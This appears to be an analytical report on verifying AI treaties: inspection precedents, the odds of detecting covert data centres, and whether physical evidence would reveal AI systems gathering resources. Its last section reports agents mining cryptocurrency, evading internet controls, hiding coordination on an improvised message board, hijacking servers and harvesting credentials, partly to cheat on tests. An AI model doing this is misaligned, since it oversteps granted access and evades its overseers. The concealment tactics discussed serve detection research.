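All three of the main precedents for inspection were in trouble, or had gone partly unused, by late 2026.

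New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired on February 5, 2026. The two countries were not negotiating a replacement at the time, according to the Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What's Next?* (2026). CFR's *Nukes Without Limits* reports that they carried out 18 inspections a year before the COVID-19 pandemic began. Inspections stopped in 2020, and Russia refused to resume them in 2022. Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023, and the United States responded by withholding its own data and refusing Russian inspections, according to NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear security.

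Other agreements had already ended in a similar way. RUSI's *New START Expiry* lists the American withdrawals from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 and from a treaty on medium-range missiles in 2019, and Russia's withdrawal from a treaty on conventional forces in 2023. In September 2026 the Kremlin said that talks on replacing New START should have started "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*). In November, the American, Russian and Chinese leaders agreed on the need to reduce nuclear risks, according to the Russian state media article *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* (Blinova, 2026).

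Satellites can still collect evidence without a treaty, although New START's ban on interfering with them expired along with the treaty. An AI treaty should therefore produce some evidence that would remain available if the treaty collapsed. For example, if chipmakers outside the suspected country keep their own sales records, the records will still exist after inspections end.

Iran has not let IAEA inspectors back into the sites that matter most, the nuclear facilities that Israel and the United States bombed in June 2025, and the agency's only inspections in the last quarter before November 2026 were at the undamaged Bushehr power plant (Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*). Iran has not said what happened to its highly enriched uranium. Shortly before the bombing, the IAEA estimated that Iran had about 440 kg of uranium enriched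 to 60%, which contains around 264 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities.

Iran declared an enrichment plant at Isfahan to the IAEA on June 12, 2025. Inspectors planned to visit the next day, but the bombing began that day. More than a year later, the IAEA still didn't know exactly where the plant was, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

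The IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, says Iran is legally obliged to grant access, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026). Iran's ambassador replies that blaming Iran for the disruption would confuse the victim with the aggressor, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026), from the Iranian state outlet Press TV. Whoever is right, countries may be reluctant to declare their data centers if they think the list could help an enemy choose targets.

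A similar gap in AI inspections would cause a different problem, because recounting the chips would not reveal how they had been used. Inspectors who returned after six months could find every chip in place even if the chips had completed a 10^27 FLOP training run in the meantime. A treaty would need records that the owner could not alter during the gap, or it would have to treat a long refusal of access as a violation.

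The chemical weapons treaty has a different problem. Its strongest power is the challenge inspection, but no country had requested one between 1997, when the treaty took effect, and July 2025, according to *Update on the Technical Secretariat’s Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) from the OPCW, which enforces the treaty. Members have instead asked for special missions, including in Syria, Ukraine and Britain. A formal challenge is a public accusation, and a government that makes one risks being wrong or facing a challenge in return.

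An inspection right that nobody uses can also become harder to use. The OPCW reports that 51 members had not named the airports or other entry points where inspectors could arrive, and 107 had provided no information about which radio frequencies inspectors could use. An AI treaty could avoid some of this by making visits to undeclared sites routine. If a random draw or a group of chips that failed to report automatically triggered an inspection, no government would have to accuse another.

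Syria shows how much inspectors depend on the host government's cooperation. It joined the chemical weapons treaty in 2013, and the OPCW long believed its declaration was incomplete but could not find everything that was missing. After the government fell in December 2024, its former weapons experts told the new authorities and inspectors about an undeclared location, which a team visited in 2026 (OPCW, 2026). In March, a UN official said that more than 100 other sites might have been involved in the program, according to Rev's transcript, *UN Security Council Meeting on 3/10/26* (2026). AFP's *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026) reports that by May, inspectors working with the new government had found dozens of undeclared bombs, rockets and other munitions, along with thousands of pages of documents.

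## How large a project could stay hidden?

Anyone hiding a data center must avoid detection through satellite images, utilities, chip records and employees who might talk, for as long as the project lasts. Several weak detection methods can therefore add up to a strong one, unless a single trick defeats them all. Published estimates of how much could stay hidden vary widely, partly because they measure different things.

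### Combining weak methods

Suppose that each of k methods has a probability p of catching a particular hidden site, and that escaping one method makes the site no more likely to escape the others. Then:

chance that at least one method catches the site = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Five methods that each catch 30% of hidden sites would together catch 83%. (The probabilities here and in the false-alarm example below are invented to show the arithmetic.)

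If all five methods instead catch the same careless 30% of evaders, together they still catch only 30%. Real methods fall somewhere between these two cases. A careful evader will push the combined rate toward 30% by choosing a disguise that defeats several methods at once.

If a data center were inside a working aluminum smelter, satellite images, thermal images, grid records and water permits might all look normal, because the smelter already has a large power line, big buildings and a lot of waste heat. An investigator who had counted those as four separate methods would have only the fifth left, perhaps chip records, and a 30% chance of detecting the project.

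| Kind of concealment | Methods it weakens together | What can still betray it |
|---|---|---|
| Site inside an industrial plant | Satellite and thermal images, grid records, water permits | Lost factory output, chip records, staff |
| Many small sites | Satellite images, grid records, permits | Extra missing chips, extra staff |
| Government control of records | Grid, permit and customs records in that country | Foreign chipmakers' records, satellites, defectors |
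| Chips that are home-made or older than the registry | Chip accounting, location checks | Buildings, electricity, staff |

Counting three kinds of evidence (buildings and energy, chips, and people) is safer than counting individual methods. If each kind has a 30% chance of revealing the project, the formula gives a 66% chance that at least one will. Even that may be too high for a government that can both falsify its factories' records and frighten its employees. An agency with good satellite images would probably gain more from an informant or chipmakers' sales records than from a second type of satellite.

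### One hidden site among 500

A method that catches most hidden sites can still be of little use if it flags too many innocent ones. Suppose a country has 500 data centers and one of them houses a forbidden project. A screening method catches 90% of such sites and wrongly flags 5% of the others. It will produce about 25 false alarms, so the chance that a flagged site is the hidden one is:

0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 25) = 3.5%

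A second, independent check with the same error rates would remove nearly all the false alarms. It would also occasionally clear the guilty site.

| Checks a site must fail | False alarms left | Chance that a flagged site is the hidden one | Chance that the hidden site is still on the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 3.5% | 90% |
| 2 | 1.2 | 39% | 81% |
| 3 | 0.06 | 92% | 73% |

Inspectors could instead visit every site that fails the first check. If a visit always settles the question, about 26 visits, instead of 500, would give them a 90% chance of finding the project. This works well if visits are routine. But if each visit is a public accusation, as under the chemical weapons treaty, 25 mistaken accusations might wreck the agreement. A second check from a distance would then be worthwhile, even though it would lower the chance of finding the project.

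The second check has to raise different false alarms from the first. Suppose the first looks for a steady electricity load, and 20 of the 25 false alarms are companies that run their computers around the clock. A thermal camera would flag the same companies because they also give off steady heat. More than 20 false alarms would remain, and a flagged site would still have only about a 4% chance of being the hidden one.

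All of this assumes that a hidden site exists. If the chance of that is 10%, a site that fails the first check has about a 1 in 280 chance of being the hidden site. If investigators instead start out thinking a hidden site is 50% likely, then visit every flagged site and find nothing, they should lower their estimate to about 9%.

### The AI Futures Project's estimate

The most detailed public attempt to quantify a covert project accompanies *AI 2040*, a July 2026 scenario by the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit known for its earlier forecast *AI 2027*. In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to slow AI development and inspect each other's chips. The nonprofit calls the scenario a recommendation rather than a prediction.

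*What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) summarizes a scenario in which two governments track down AI chips. Companies that bought more than 10,000 H100-equivalents declare them first. Within a year, every company with more than 0.001% of the world's computing capacity, or about 2,800 H100-equivalents, has accounted for its holdings. About 1% of sales remain untraced, mostly because smugglers didn't record their customers or owners had retired the chips. Analysts later find half of the missing 1% with satellite images, and both governments offer cash and amnesty to anyone who reports the rest.

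These events are fictional, but a supplement on covert projects estimates how much computing capacity a real cheater could acquire. It assumes that China starts diverting chips a year before the deal and does it well, and that the United States also carries out its side competently. It estimates with 80% confidence that China could acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing capacity before the United States had "unambiguous evidence" of a violation. The median is about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, not counting the chance of later detection. In the scenario itself, the covert project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, compared with about 200 million worldwide at the start of 2029.

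*Introducing Plan A* (2026), an Astral Codex Ten blog post by Scott Alexander, who helped write the scenario, sounds more optimistic. It reports that the two governments could track down 98.5% of existing chips. The post treats the remaining 1.5% first as a share of all the world's chips and later as a share of China's own. The first reading is more likely, because 1.5% is close to the top of the supplement's range. On that reading, 1.5% of 200 million H100-equivalents is 3 million. On the second, if China owned, say, 15% of the total, 1.5% of its share would be only 450,000.

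Although either number is a small percentage, it represents a lot of computing power. A cluster of 500,000 H100s could finish the 10^27 FLOP run in about 58 days, and 3 million could finish it in 10 days.

Smuggling offers a rough check on these estimates. Epoch AI's median of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents would be only 0.3% of the world total in the scenario. More recently, *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) cited SemiAnalysis data showing more than 1.5 GW of restricted Nvidia chips in China. At 0.8 to 1.3 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, that would be at least 1.2 to 1.9 million H100-equivalents. China may therefore already have obtained about as many chips in violation of American rules as the AI Futures Project's median for 2029. However, those chips are spread among many buyers, and American analysts evidently know about a lot of them.

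The estimate also sets a high bar for detection, since the United States might notice something and still lack unambiguous evidence of a violation. At the efficiency of Stargate Abilene, 500,000 H100-equivalents would draw about 400 MW, and satellites could easily see a site that large if nobody disguised it. The scenario predicts that by 2040 better technology, such as lie detectors, would make governments very confident that no covert project existed. It also predicts, with less certainty, that investigators would very likely detect a project of this size even without such technology.

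### How long a small project would take

According to Astral Codex Ten, the AI Futures Project calculates that the hidden 1.5% would need more than a decade to produce AI powerful enough to give its owner a decisive advantage. The reasoning is that researchers with fewer chips can run fewer experiments. Larsen (2026), in *Plan A*, gives the team's current best guess that ten times less computing makes the final stretch of AI progress six times slower, with an 80% confidence interval of 3.5 to 8. As a formula:

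slowdown = 6^(log10 of the leading company's computing ÷ the hidden project's computing)

For a rough check, assume that a leading company in 2029 would use 20 million H100-equivalents for research. Hamamoto reports an estimate from one of the scenario's authors that, in an unrestricted race, AI would take about a year to get from automating programming to being able to seize power. A hidden project starting from the same point would then need:

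| Hidden H100-equivalents | Years needed | With the 80% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 18 | 7 to 28 |
| 1.5 million | 8 | 4 to 10 |
| 3 million | 4 | 3 to 6 |

The team's own model is more detailed, and the 20 million figure is an assumption. But this rough calculation supports "more than a decade" for the smaller project, not for one with 1.5% of the world's chips. Anyone relying on the "more than a decade" figure should first check which project it refers to.

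Larsen writes that many team members had different intuitions about covert projects and that they are still substantially uncertain. One open question is whether companies can prevent the theft of model weights, the numbers that make up a finished model. A project that stole a leading model could skip years of work. Another is how much a hidden project could gain by training its own model on the answers of a stronger one. The scenario's rules would also help a hidden project, because companies would have to publish nearly all their research and its team could read it.

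### What the critics say

A reader who commented on the AI Futures Project's announcement worries less about covert projects if governments dismantle the industry that makes advanced chips, a stricter plan than the scenario's own. Under the stricter plan, the reader thinks spies would have a better than 70% chance of exposing a covert project, and that the other side would then very likely bomb it. The reader expects the United States and China to know this and not try, and thinks nobody else could hide 100,000 GPUs. The reader considers the scenario's own plan more vulnerable because a hidden project could connect its AI to the huge computing clusters and robot workforce that the plan allows. The reader also says GPUs mostly break after about five years, which seems too pessimistic given the failure rate in Meta's Llama 3 run.

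The scenario's defenders replied that each government could gain power by secretly building a stronger AI than the deal allows, even if both feared AI. They also argued that a hidden project's importance depends on what everyone else is doing. If the rest of the world keeps improving its AI under supervision, 100,000 hidden GPUs give a project little advantage. Under a complete halt, a project with the same GPUs could slowly pull ahead of everyone else, perhaps with methods ten or a hundred times as efficient as those used before the halt. A stricter treaty therefore needs better detection, but it would also give cheaters more reason to hide.

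Another commenter objected to relying on large data centers, since researchers might discover a way to make AI superhuman on modest hardware. Inspectors would then be looking for a room rather than an industrial site, and most of the evidence from buildings and electricity would disappear. Astral Codex Ten accepts a slower version of this problem and treats it as a reason for the parties to get what they want from the deal within a few decades.

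Tom Davidson, whose criticism Larsen summarizes, worries about chips that are in the open. Under the scenario, countries would keep building supervised data centers and could quickly switch the chips in them to dangerous research if the agreement collapsed. With 200 million chips in the open, a government might gain more by breaking the agreement publicly than by hiding half a million chips beforehand.

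### Six layers, of which three work on a hidden site

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Baker and four colleagues, combines six layers of verification: security features in the chips, two kinds of monitoring device attached to them, whistleblower programs, staff interviews, and national intelligence. The paper treats the layers as largely independent, so a cheater would have to defeat all of them.

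That is a good design for a declared data center. At an undeclared one, nobody has attached the devices, and the owner can keep the chips from responding to outside checks, so only the three human layers remain. If each layer has a 30% chance of detection, the combined chance falls from 88% with six layers to 66% with three. Interviews also help little until inspectors know whom to interview. The paper treats finding hidden data centers and scattered collections of chips as a separate task from checking known ones, and its technical layers mostly help with checking known ones.

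Scher and Thiergart put more weight on tracking the chips themselves. The MIRI proposal by Scher and colleagues does too, and adds inspections and intelligence. This approach works best for imported chips. For chips that a country makes itself, or diverted before the count began, it relies on the same informants and inspectors as the six-layer scheme.

MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* reaches the most confident conclusion of these works, that its methods together make it "highly unlikely" that anyone could keep a scattered training operation secret. One method is inspection, which treaty members could carry out at random or at sites they suspect. An evader could disguise the internet traffic between sites, but equipment at one site might still contain evidence that leads to the rest. MIRI wants governments to adopt such a treaty, and its conclusion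 rests on argument because nobody has tested the methods together.

MIRI's conclusion also doesn't directly contradict the AI Futures Project's. MIRI considers an operation that has to keep communicating while a strict treaty is in force, whereas the AI Futures Project asks how many chips a state could take before a treaty begins. They could both be right if chips are easy to hide but hard to use secretly. Harack concludes more generally that governments could verify many kinds of AI agreement without speculative new technology, even under pessimistic assumptions. Whether they could verify a particular agreement depends on what it bans, since a rule about very large training runs is far easier to check than one that covers a single room of chips.

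### Insiders and spies

An informant can reveal what a building is for, which satellites cannot show. Informants are also useful when one disguise defeats several sensors at once, because the people who work inside can still see what the disguise hides.

A tip also solves much of the false-alarm problem. In the example with 500 data centers, each site starts with a 1 in 500 chance of being the hidden one. Suppose an informant names a site, and informants are 50 times as likely to name the hidden site as any particular innocent one. The chance rises to about 9%. If the site then also fails the screening check, it rises to 64%. Together, the tip and the failed check would justify a visit, though neither alone would justify an accusation.

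Larger projects are harder to keep secret because more people know about them:

chance of a leak in a year = 1 − (1 − r)^N

If each person who knows about a project has a 1 in 1,000 chance of revealing it in a given year, a team of 50 has a 5% chance of a leak that year, and a team of 500 has a 39% chance. For 3,000 people, the number who worked at Stargate Abilene in July 2025, the chance is 95%. The 1 in 1,000 rate is invented, and most construction workers would not know what they were building, so fewer than 3,000 people could reveal it. A project that used AI for much of its programming and research would need fewer people.

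Governments can further reduce the risk of leaks. After Edward Snowden leaked National Security Agency secrets in 2013, the agency began monitoring its staff for unusual behavior and requiring two authorized people to approve sensitive tasks, according to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?*. During the Second World War, the scientists who designed the first atomic bombs at Los Alamos lived on site and had only restricted contact with the outside world.

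Los Alamos also shows the limits of isolation. Two of its physicists, Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, gave bomb secrets to the Soviet Union before the American public learned of the project in 1945. Isolation can attract attention too. If a few hundred well-known AI researchers stopped publishing and moved to the same remote town, rival governments would want to know why.

AI might make human sources more valuable. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), published in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, argues that AI will make technical spying cheap, spread disinformation worldwide and perhaps make electronic communications less secure. Officers would then need trusted people to tell them what was real. The article also warns that counterintelligence services could use AI to predict where foreign officers will operate, which would make those people harder to meet. The CIA recruits human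 sources, so its journal is not a neutral judge of their importance, but the argument fits how most of the secret weapons programs were exposed.

IFP, an American think tank, recommends that intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor AI computing without the other country's cooperation. This work would be worth starting before any treaty, because a government that begins recruiting sources only after it suspects a hidden project may need years to place anyone close enough to confirm it.

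### Surviving every month

A covert project has to stay secret long enough to finish. If the chance of exposure each month is q, then:

chance of staying hidden for m months = (1 − q)^m

The nine weapons programs described earlier stayed hidden for a median of six years, which corresponds to a monthly chance of exposure, q, of about 1%. At that rate, a project that spent two years building a data center and 100 days training would have about a 77% chance of finishing in secret. A project that needed ten years would have about a 31% chance. If a treaty raised q to 5%, the shorter project's chance would fall to 25% and the longer one's to almost zero.

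Historical detection rates are probably too high, because they omit programs that are still secret. The risk of detection also changes over time. Stored chips attract little attention, whereas construction brings in outsiders and leaves a visible site. The calculation still shows that a cheater must choose between a large site, which can finish quickly but is easy to notice, and a small one, which is hard to notice but needs years in which somebody might talk.

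The long, slow project modeled by the AI Futures Project would therefore run a serious risk of exposure. A single large training run is harder for investigators to catch, because it can finish before an ordinary leak or investigation would expose it.

### What investigators would probably notice, by size

The table below gives judgments based on the evidence, since nobody has tested these methods against a deliberately hidden AI site. The judgments are for one site that exists for two to three years and contains H100s at 1.3 kilowatts each. "Probable" means a better than even chance that the method would raise serious suspicion in that time, "possible" means roughly 10 to 50%, and "unlikely" means less than 10%.

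A company would struggle to hide a project much larger than 10 MW from its own government if the government was looking for it. A government with its own chips and a good industrial disguise could perhaps hide 100 MW from a rival for long enough to complete a training run above California's threshold for a frontier model. At 1 GW, secrecy would depend on many people staying silent and several weak detection methods all failing. As chips become more efficient, each of these power levels will support more computing.

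| | Under 1 MW | 10 MW | 100 MW | 1 GW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100s | Under 770 | 7,700 | 77,000 | 770,000 |
| FLOP in 100 days | Under 2.7 × 10^24 | 2.7 × 10^25 | 2.7 × 10^26 | 2.7 × 10^27 |
| Satellite images, undisguised site | Unlikely | Possible | Probable | Probable |
| Satellite images, site inside an industrial plant | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely | Possible |
| Utility records and permits, used by the site's own government | Unlikely | Possible | Probable | Probable |
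| Electricity measurements by a foreign government | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely | Possible |
| Random checks, if the chips came from a national list | Unlikely | Possible | Probable | Probable |
| Chip accounting, if the chips were never listed | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely | Possible |
| Insiders and spies | Unlikely | Possible | Possible | Probable |

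## Would the same evidence reveal an AI system acquiring resources for itself?

An AI system could gather computing power that nobody meant it to have. Satellite images and chip records usually wouldn't show this at first, because the system would be using existing chips and buildings. The people who run the machines or pay the bills would be most likely to notice. Physical evidence becomes useful once the system needs new chips, electricity or land to keep growing, but its purchases may then look like an ordinary company's.

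### Three ways to gain resources

An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks on its own, for example by running programs or placing orders. An agent could take over or rent computers without permission. An AI system could also get a company or government agency to buy computing power for it, by giving advice that people follow or by using spending authority they have given it. Finally, a developer could quietly let its AI systems decide how it expands, including how many chips to buy and what to use them for.

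| Case | Where the first signs appear | What physical evidence adds |
|---|---|---|
| An agent takes or rents computing power | Security alerts, cloud bills, account records, unexplained load | Very little while the agent uses existing machines |
| An AI system gets an organization to buy for it | Proposals, approvals, payments | Confirms that the equipment exists |
| A developer lets AI systems run its expansion | Internal decisions, records of chip use | Shows how large the expansion is, but not who is steering it |

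Theorists have long expected that AI systems with many different goals would seek resources. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that even a chess-playing program could have a reason to seek more computing power, because that would help it win more games. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later called this pattern instrumental convergence. Critics doubt that real AI systems have the kind of goals the argument requires. It works best for a system whose goal is to get as much of something as possible over a long period, whereas a system with a limited task may need few resources, and developers can train it to respect limits. A common reply is that extra computing power and access help with almost any task that is hard enough, even if the system has no grand ambition.

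### What AI systems can do in tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has measured some of the skills an AI system would need to spread copies of itself across the internet. *RepliBench* divides these skills into four abilities: obtaining the model's weights, obtaining money or computing power, starting copies on new machines, and keeping them running when people try to regain control. The tests ran in closed environments and used simulated payment and cloud services where possible.

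AISI first tested seven models on 20 groups of tasks. In 15 of the groups, the best model had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. Models were good at using cloud providers' websites and handling cryptocurrency, but they failed the identity check completely. AISI expected models to do better on the identity check as they got better at generating images.

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives later results for 11 of the 20 groups. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, while two models available by summer 2025 succeeded more than 60% of the time. They were best at getting computing power and money, and worse at starting copies and keeping them running. AISI had not seen any model try to replicate without being told to.

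These results are more than a year old and probably understate what current models can do. But the tasks were simplified, and a real attempt would have to complete all the steps in a row without anyone noticing. In another laboratory test with a similar limitation, AI models copied themselves onto other servers by exploiting security flaws. A cybersecurity expert quoted in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* thought this was probably a first, but noted that the researchers had planted the flaws and that ordinary malware has been copying itself for decades.

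### What agents have done without permission

The clearest case of an agent diverting computing power comes from a team linked to the Chinese company Alibaba. *Let It Flow* (2025) describes how the team was using reinforcement learning to train an agent called ROME when the cloud service's firewall flagged suspicious traffic from the training servers. The researchers suspected a wrong setting or an outside attacker, but the alerts kept coming back. They compared the times of the alerts with the agent's logs and found that ROME had used some of the GPUs assigned to its training to mine cryptocurrency, and had opened a connection to a computer outside the company.

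Nobody had asked the agent to do either, and its tasks didn't require it. *Let It Flow* calls the behavior a side effect of training an agent to use tools. The logs are good evidence of what the agent did, but they don't establish that it was pursuing money. The account gives no figure for how many GPUs the agent diverted or how much it mined.

A larger incident took place at OpenAI in July 2026, during internal tests of how well its models could hack. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that agents got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet and apart from one another. They improvised a message board, which let them pool work and computing power across separate tests. One agent took control of a customer's program on Modal, a cloud platform, which became a base for later attacks. Agents also ran code on dozens of servers at Hugging Face,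 a company that hosts AI models and data, and gained full control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

OpenAI concludes that the agents were mainly trying to cheat on a very hard test by finding the answers. Some stopped their own tasks and began gaining access and collecting passwords that might be useful to the group. Others noticed this and refused to take part. This supports the modest version of the theory, in which agents gather resources because a task is hard. It is much weaker evidence that they had lasting goals of their own.

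Other disclosures mostly concern unauthorized access. An agent would need such access to take over computers, but gaining it is not the same as building up computing power. Anthropic said in July 2026 that some of its models, including Mythos 5, had gained access to real-world systems during security testing. A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). By September 26, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organizations of "misaligned agent activity" linked to its models, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). In October, OpenAI disclosed four more incidents involving financial, medical and government data. It rated two of them critical but had taken months to discover or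 disclose them, according to Forlini's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026).

### Why the building looks the same

None of the signs that exposed ROME or the OpenAI agents came from a satellite, a utility or a customs office. Mining cryptocurrency probably uses about as much power as training a model on the same GPU, so ROME's mining would hardly have changed the site's electricity use. Readings from the chips could have shown that the chips had stopped training, but only the operator had access to them.

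An agent that ran copies of itself would need few chips at first. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 1,000 gigabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so one copy fits on two standard servers with eight chips each. Those 16 chips draw about 21 kilowatts. In a data center with 100,000 H100s, that is 0.016% of the load, far less than the normal variation from hour to hour.

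If the agent rented the chips, somebody would have to pay for them. Suppose an H100 costs $2.50 an hour:

| Copies | H100s | Power | Rent per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 21 kW | $29,000 |
| 100 | 1,600 | 2 MW | $2.9 million |
| 480 | 7,700 | 10 MW | $14 million |

Satellites could reliably detect an undisguised 10 MW data center built for the purpose. But an agent could run 480 copies on rented chips in existing data centers without any new construction. The payments would be easier to notice. An agent with no legitimate business would need to earn, steal or borrow $14 million a month, and if it used someone else's account, the account's owner would get the bill.

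An agent that took over idle machines would not leave a bill for rented chips, but the machines' owner could notice that they were busy, hot or slow. At OpenAI, heavy traffic from the agents crashed an internal software server on July 4. The company repaired the server and resumed the tests without realizing how much the agents had been communicating. In late May, a team had seen one agent using the message board and getting onto the internet, but the leaders who responded to the July incident didn't understand what this meant. An alert exposed the operation on July 19, 54 days after an agent first reached the internet. OpenAI says its monitoring of the models' written reasoning would have raised the alarm more than a day before the Hugging Face breach, but the company had not applied it to these tests.

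### Customer checks and split jobs

Cloud providers know more about their customers than any outside observer. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) lists names, billing addresses, card details, internet addresses and login times among the data that providers keep. Providers also record how many machines a customer reserves, for how long, and how much data moves between the machines, but they don't normally look at the customer's code or data.

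An identity check makes it harder for an agent to open an account in a false name, but it does much less to stop an agent from using the account of a real customer who has already passed the check. The OpenAI agents got into Hugging Face partly with passwords that its users had accidentally exposed online. A person could also open an account and let an agent use it. Providers therefore need to watch for changes in how an account is used, such as a small business suddenly renting hundreds of AI chips.

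A customer could also split one large job into several smaller ones to stay below a reporting threshold. To detect this, Seferis and Fist propose that the provider first compare each job with three limits: its total computing, its speed, and how fast its servers exchange data. The provider would classify a job as training if it exceeds all three limits, and as possible training if it exceeds only one or two. To enforce a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations, they suggest setting the limit for a single job at about 10^24.

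The provider then adds up each customer's suspicious jobs. If a customer divided a 10^26 run into 50 consecutive jobs of 2 × 10^24 each, every job would count as at least possible training, and their sum would reach the threshold. The provider also checks whether jobs running at the same time exchange a lot of data with one another. Adding activity to disguise a job wouldn't help, because it can only raise the totals.

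A customer could stay below the speed limit by training slowly. Seferis and Fist accept this, and would set the limit so that a frontier run below it would take at least three to four years, by which time the model would be out of date. About 2,600 H100s running at 40% of their peak speed could perform 10^26 operations in three years. That many chips could also hold more than 160 copies of the trillion-parameter model. A limit designed to catch large training runs could therefore miss an AI agent that only runs copies of itself.

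The proposal also depends on providers sharing their records with one another or with a regulator, which they only partly do today. It assumes that fewer than ten providers can support frontier training. The sums would be wrong if a provider outside the group offered enough chips, or if the customer used several identities that nobody had connected.

Low-communication training is another weak point. Seferis and Fist argue that training would still exchange large amounts of data at regular intervals even if communication were cut a thousandfold. This is plausible for big models, because at 4 bits per parameter, a trillion-parameter model still sends 500 gigabytes each time its copies merge. But their method would fail if separate groups could train almost independently and combine their work at the end. Their argument is based on how training works, and a trial on real cloud records would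 show how many ordinary customers the method flags by mistake.

### When growth needs new hardware

An AI agent that keeps renting more chips will eventually run into a shortage. Its cloud provider may then order more chips, apply for more power and construct another building. These steps leave the usual traces, but under the name of the provider, which may believe it is meeting ordinary demand. Investigators who traced the chips to the building would find a real company with real invoices, and would have to look at its customers to find the agent.

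Owning the hardware would expose the AI system to more scrutiny. At $31,000 each, 7,700 H100s cost about $240 million. The system would have to buy chips from the same manufacturers as a human buyer, wait in the same grid queues and get the same permits. It would also need people, or robots bought from a supplier, to do the physical work.

If an agent managed to double its number of copies every month by renting or taking over machines, it would grow from one copy to 480 in about nine months. A large data center takes 18 to 30 months to build. Physical monitoring could therefore limit how far an AI system grows in the long run, but it would probably come too late to catch the early stages.

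### Whose purpose does a purchase serve?

AI systems already have some ability to spend money. Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) points out that cryptocurrency lets agents set up businesses and exchange funds. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers more than 1,000 publicly listed finance tools that connect to AI systems. Between December 2024 and July 2025, a growing share of new tools let AI systems carry out transactions as well as read data. The listings show what developers offer, but AISI did not check that the tools worked as described.

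No AI system bought chips or land in any of the incidents described above. If one did so through a company, every document could be genuine. The company might have a legitimate business, and a manager might have approved the order after reading a sensible forecast from the AI system. Counting the chips would confirm that the order was real, but it wouldn't show whether the forecast served the company or the AI system that wrote it.

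Records of the decision would be more useful. Investigators would want to know who first proposed the purchase, what information the approver saw, and whether anyone compared the forecast with an independent one. If managers had approved all 400 proposals from an AI system, most of them within minutes, their signatures would be little evidence of who was in charge. This would not prove that the system had its own aims, since the proposals might all have been good.

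Ownership records could show which people control the company and receive its profits. An owner who cannot explain what the business does, or who takes instructions from an AI system, would deserve a closer look. But a well-known AI developer's ownership would look normal even if AI systems were making most of the decisions.

Records of how the chips are used would then matter most. If a developer cannot account for 5% of the chip time at a 100 MW site, the gap is equivalent to about 3,850 H100s working full time, enough to run 240 copies of the trillion-parameter model. Failed experiments or sloppy bookkeeping might explain the gap, but it is large enough to investigate. The AI system must not be able to edit the records, and suppliers, banks and cloud companies should keep their own copies.

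In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a report from the safety organization Apollo Research, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) worry about AI systems that developers use only inside their own companies. Such a system could help run AI research while covertly pursuing other goals and building up access to resources. They also consider the danger that a developer could gain enormous power without outsiders noticing, even if its AI systems are obedient. Their proposals include a board to oversee internal use, a team to monitor it, and confidential reports to government agencies about what the systems can do.

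Existing laws might already cover some of this. Stix and colleagues reviewed more than 20 passed or proposed legal texts in the United States and the European Union, and found that the word "deploy" could usually be read to include use inside a company. They also suggest governments could offer developers access to energy in return for this information. When a developer applies for power, the government could ask how much of the expansion AI systems are directing.
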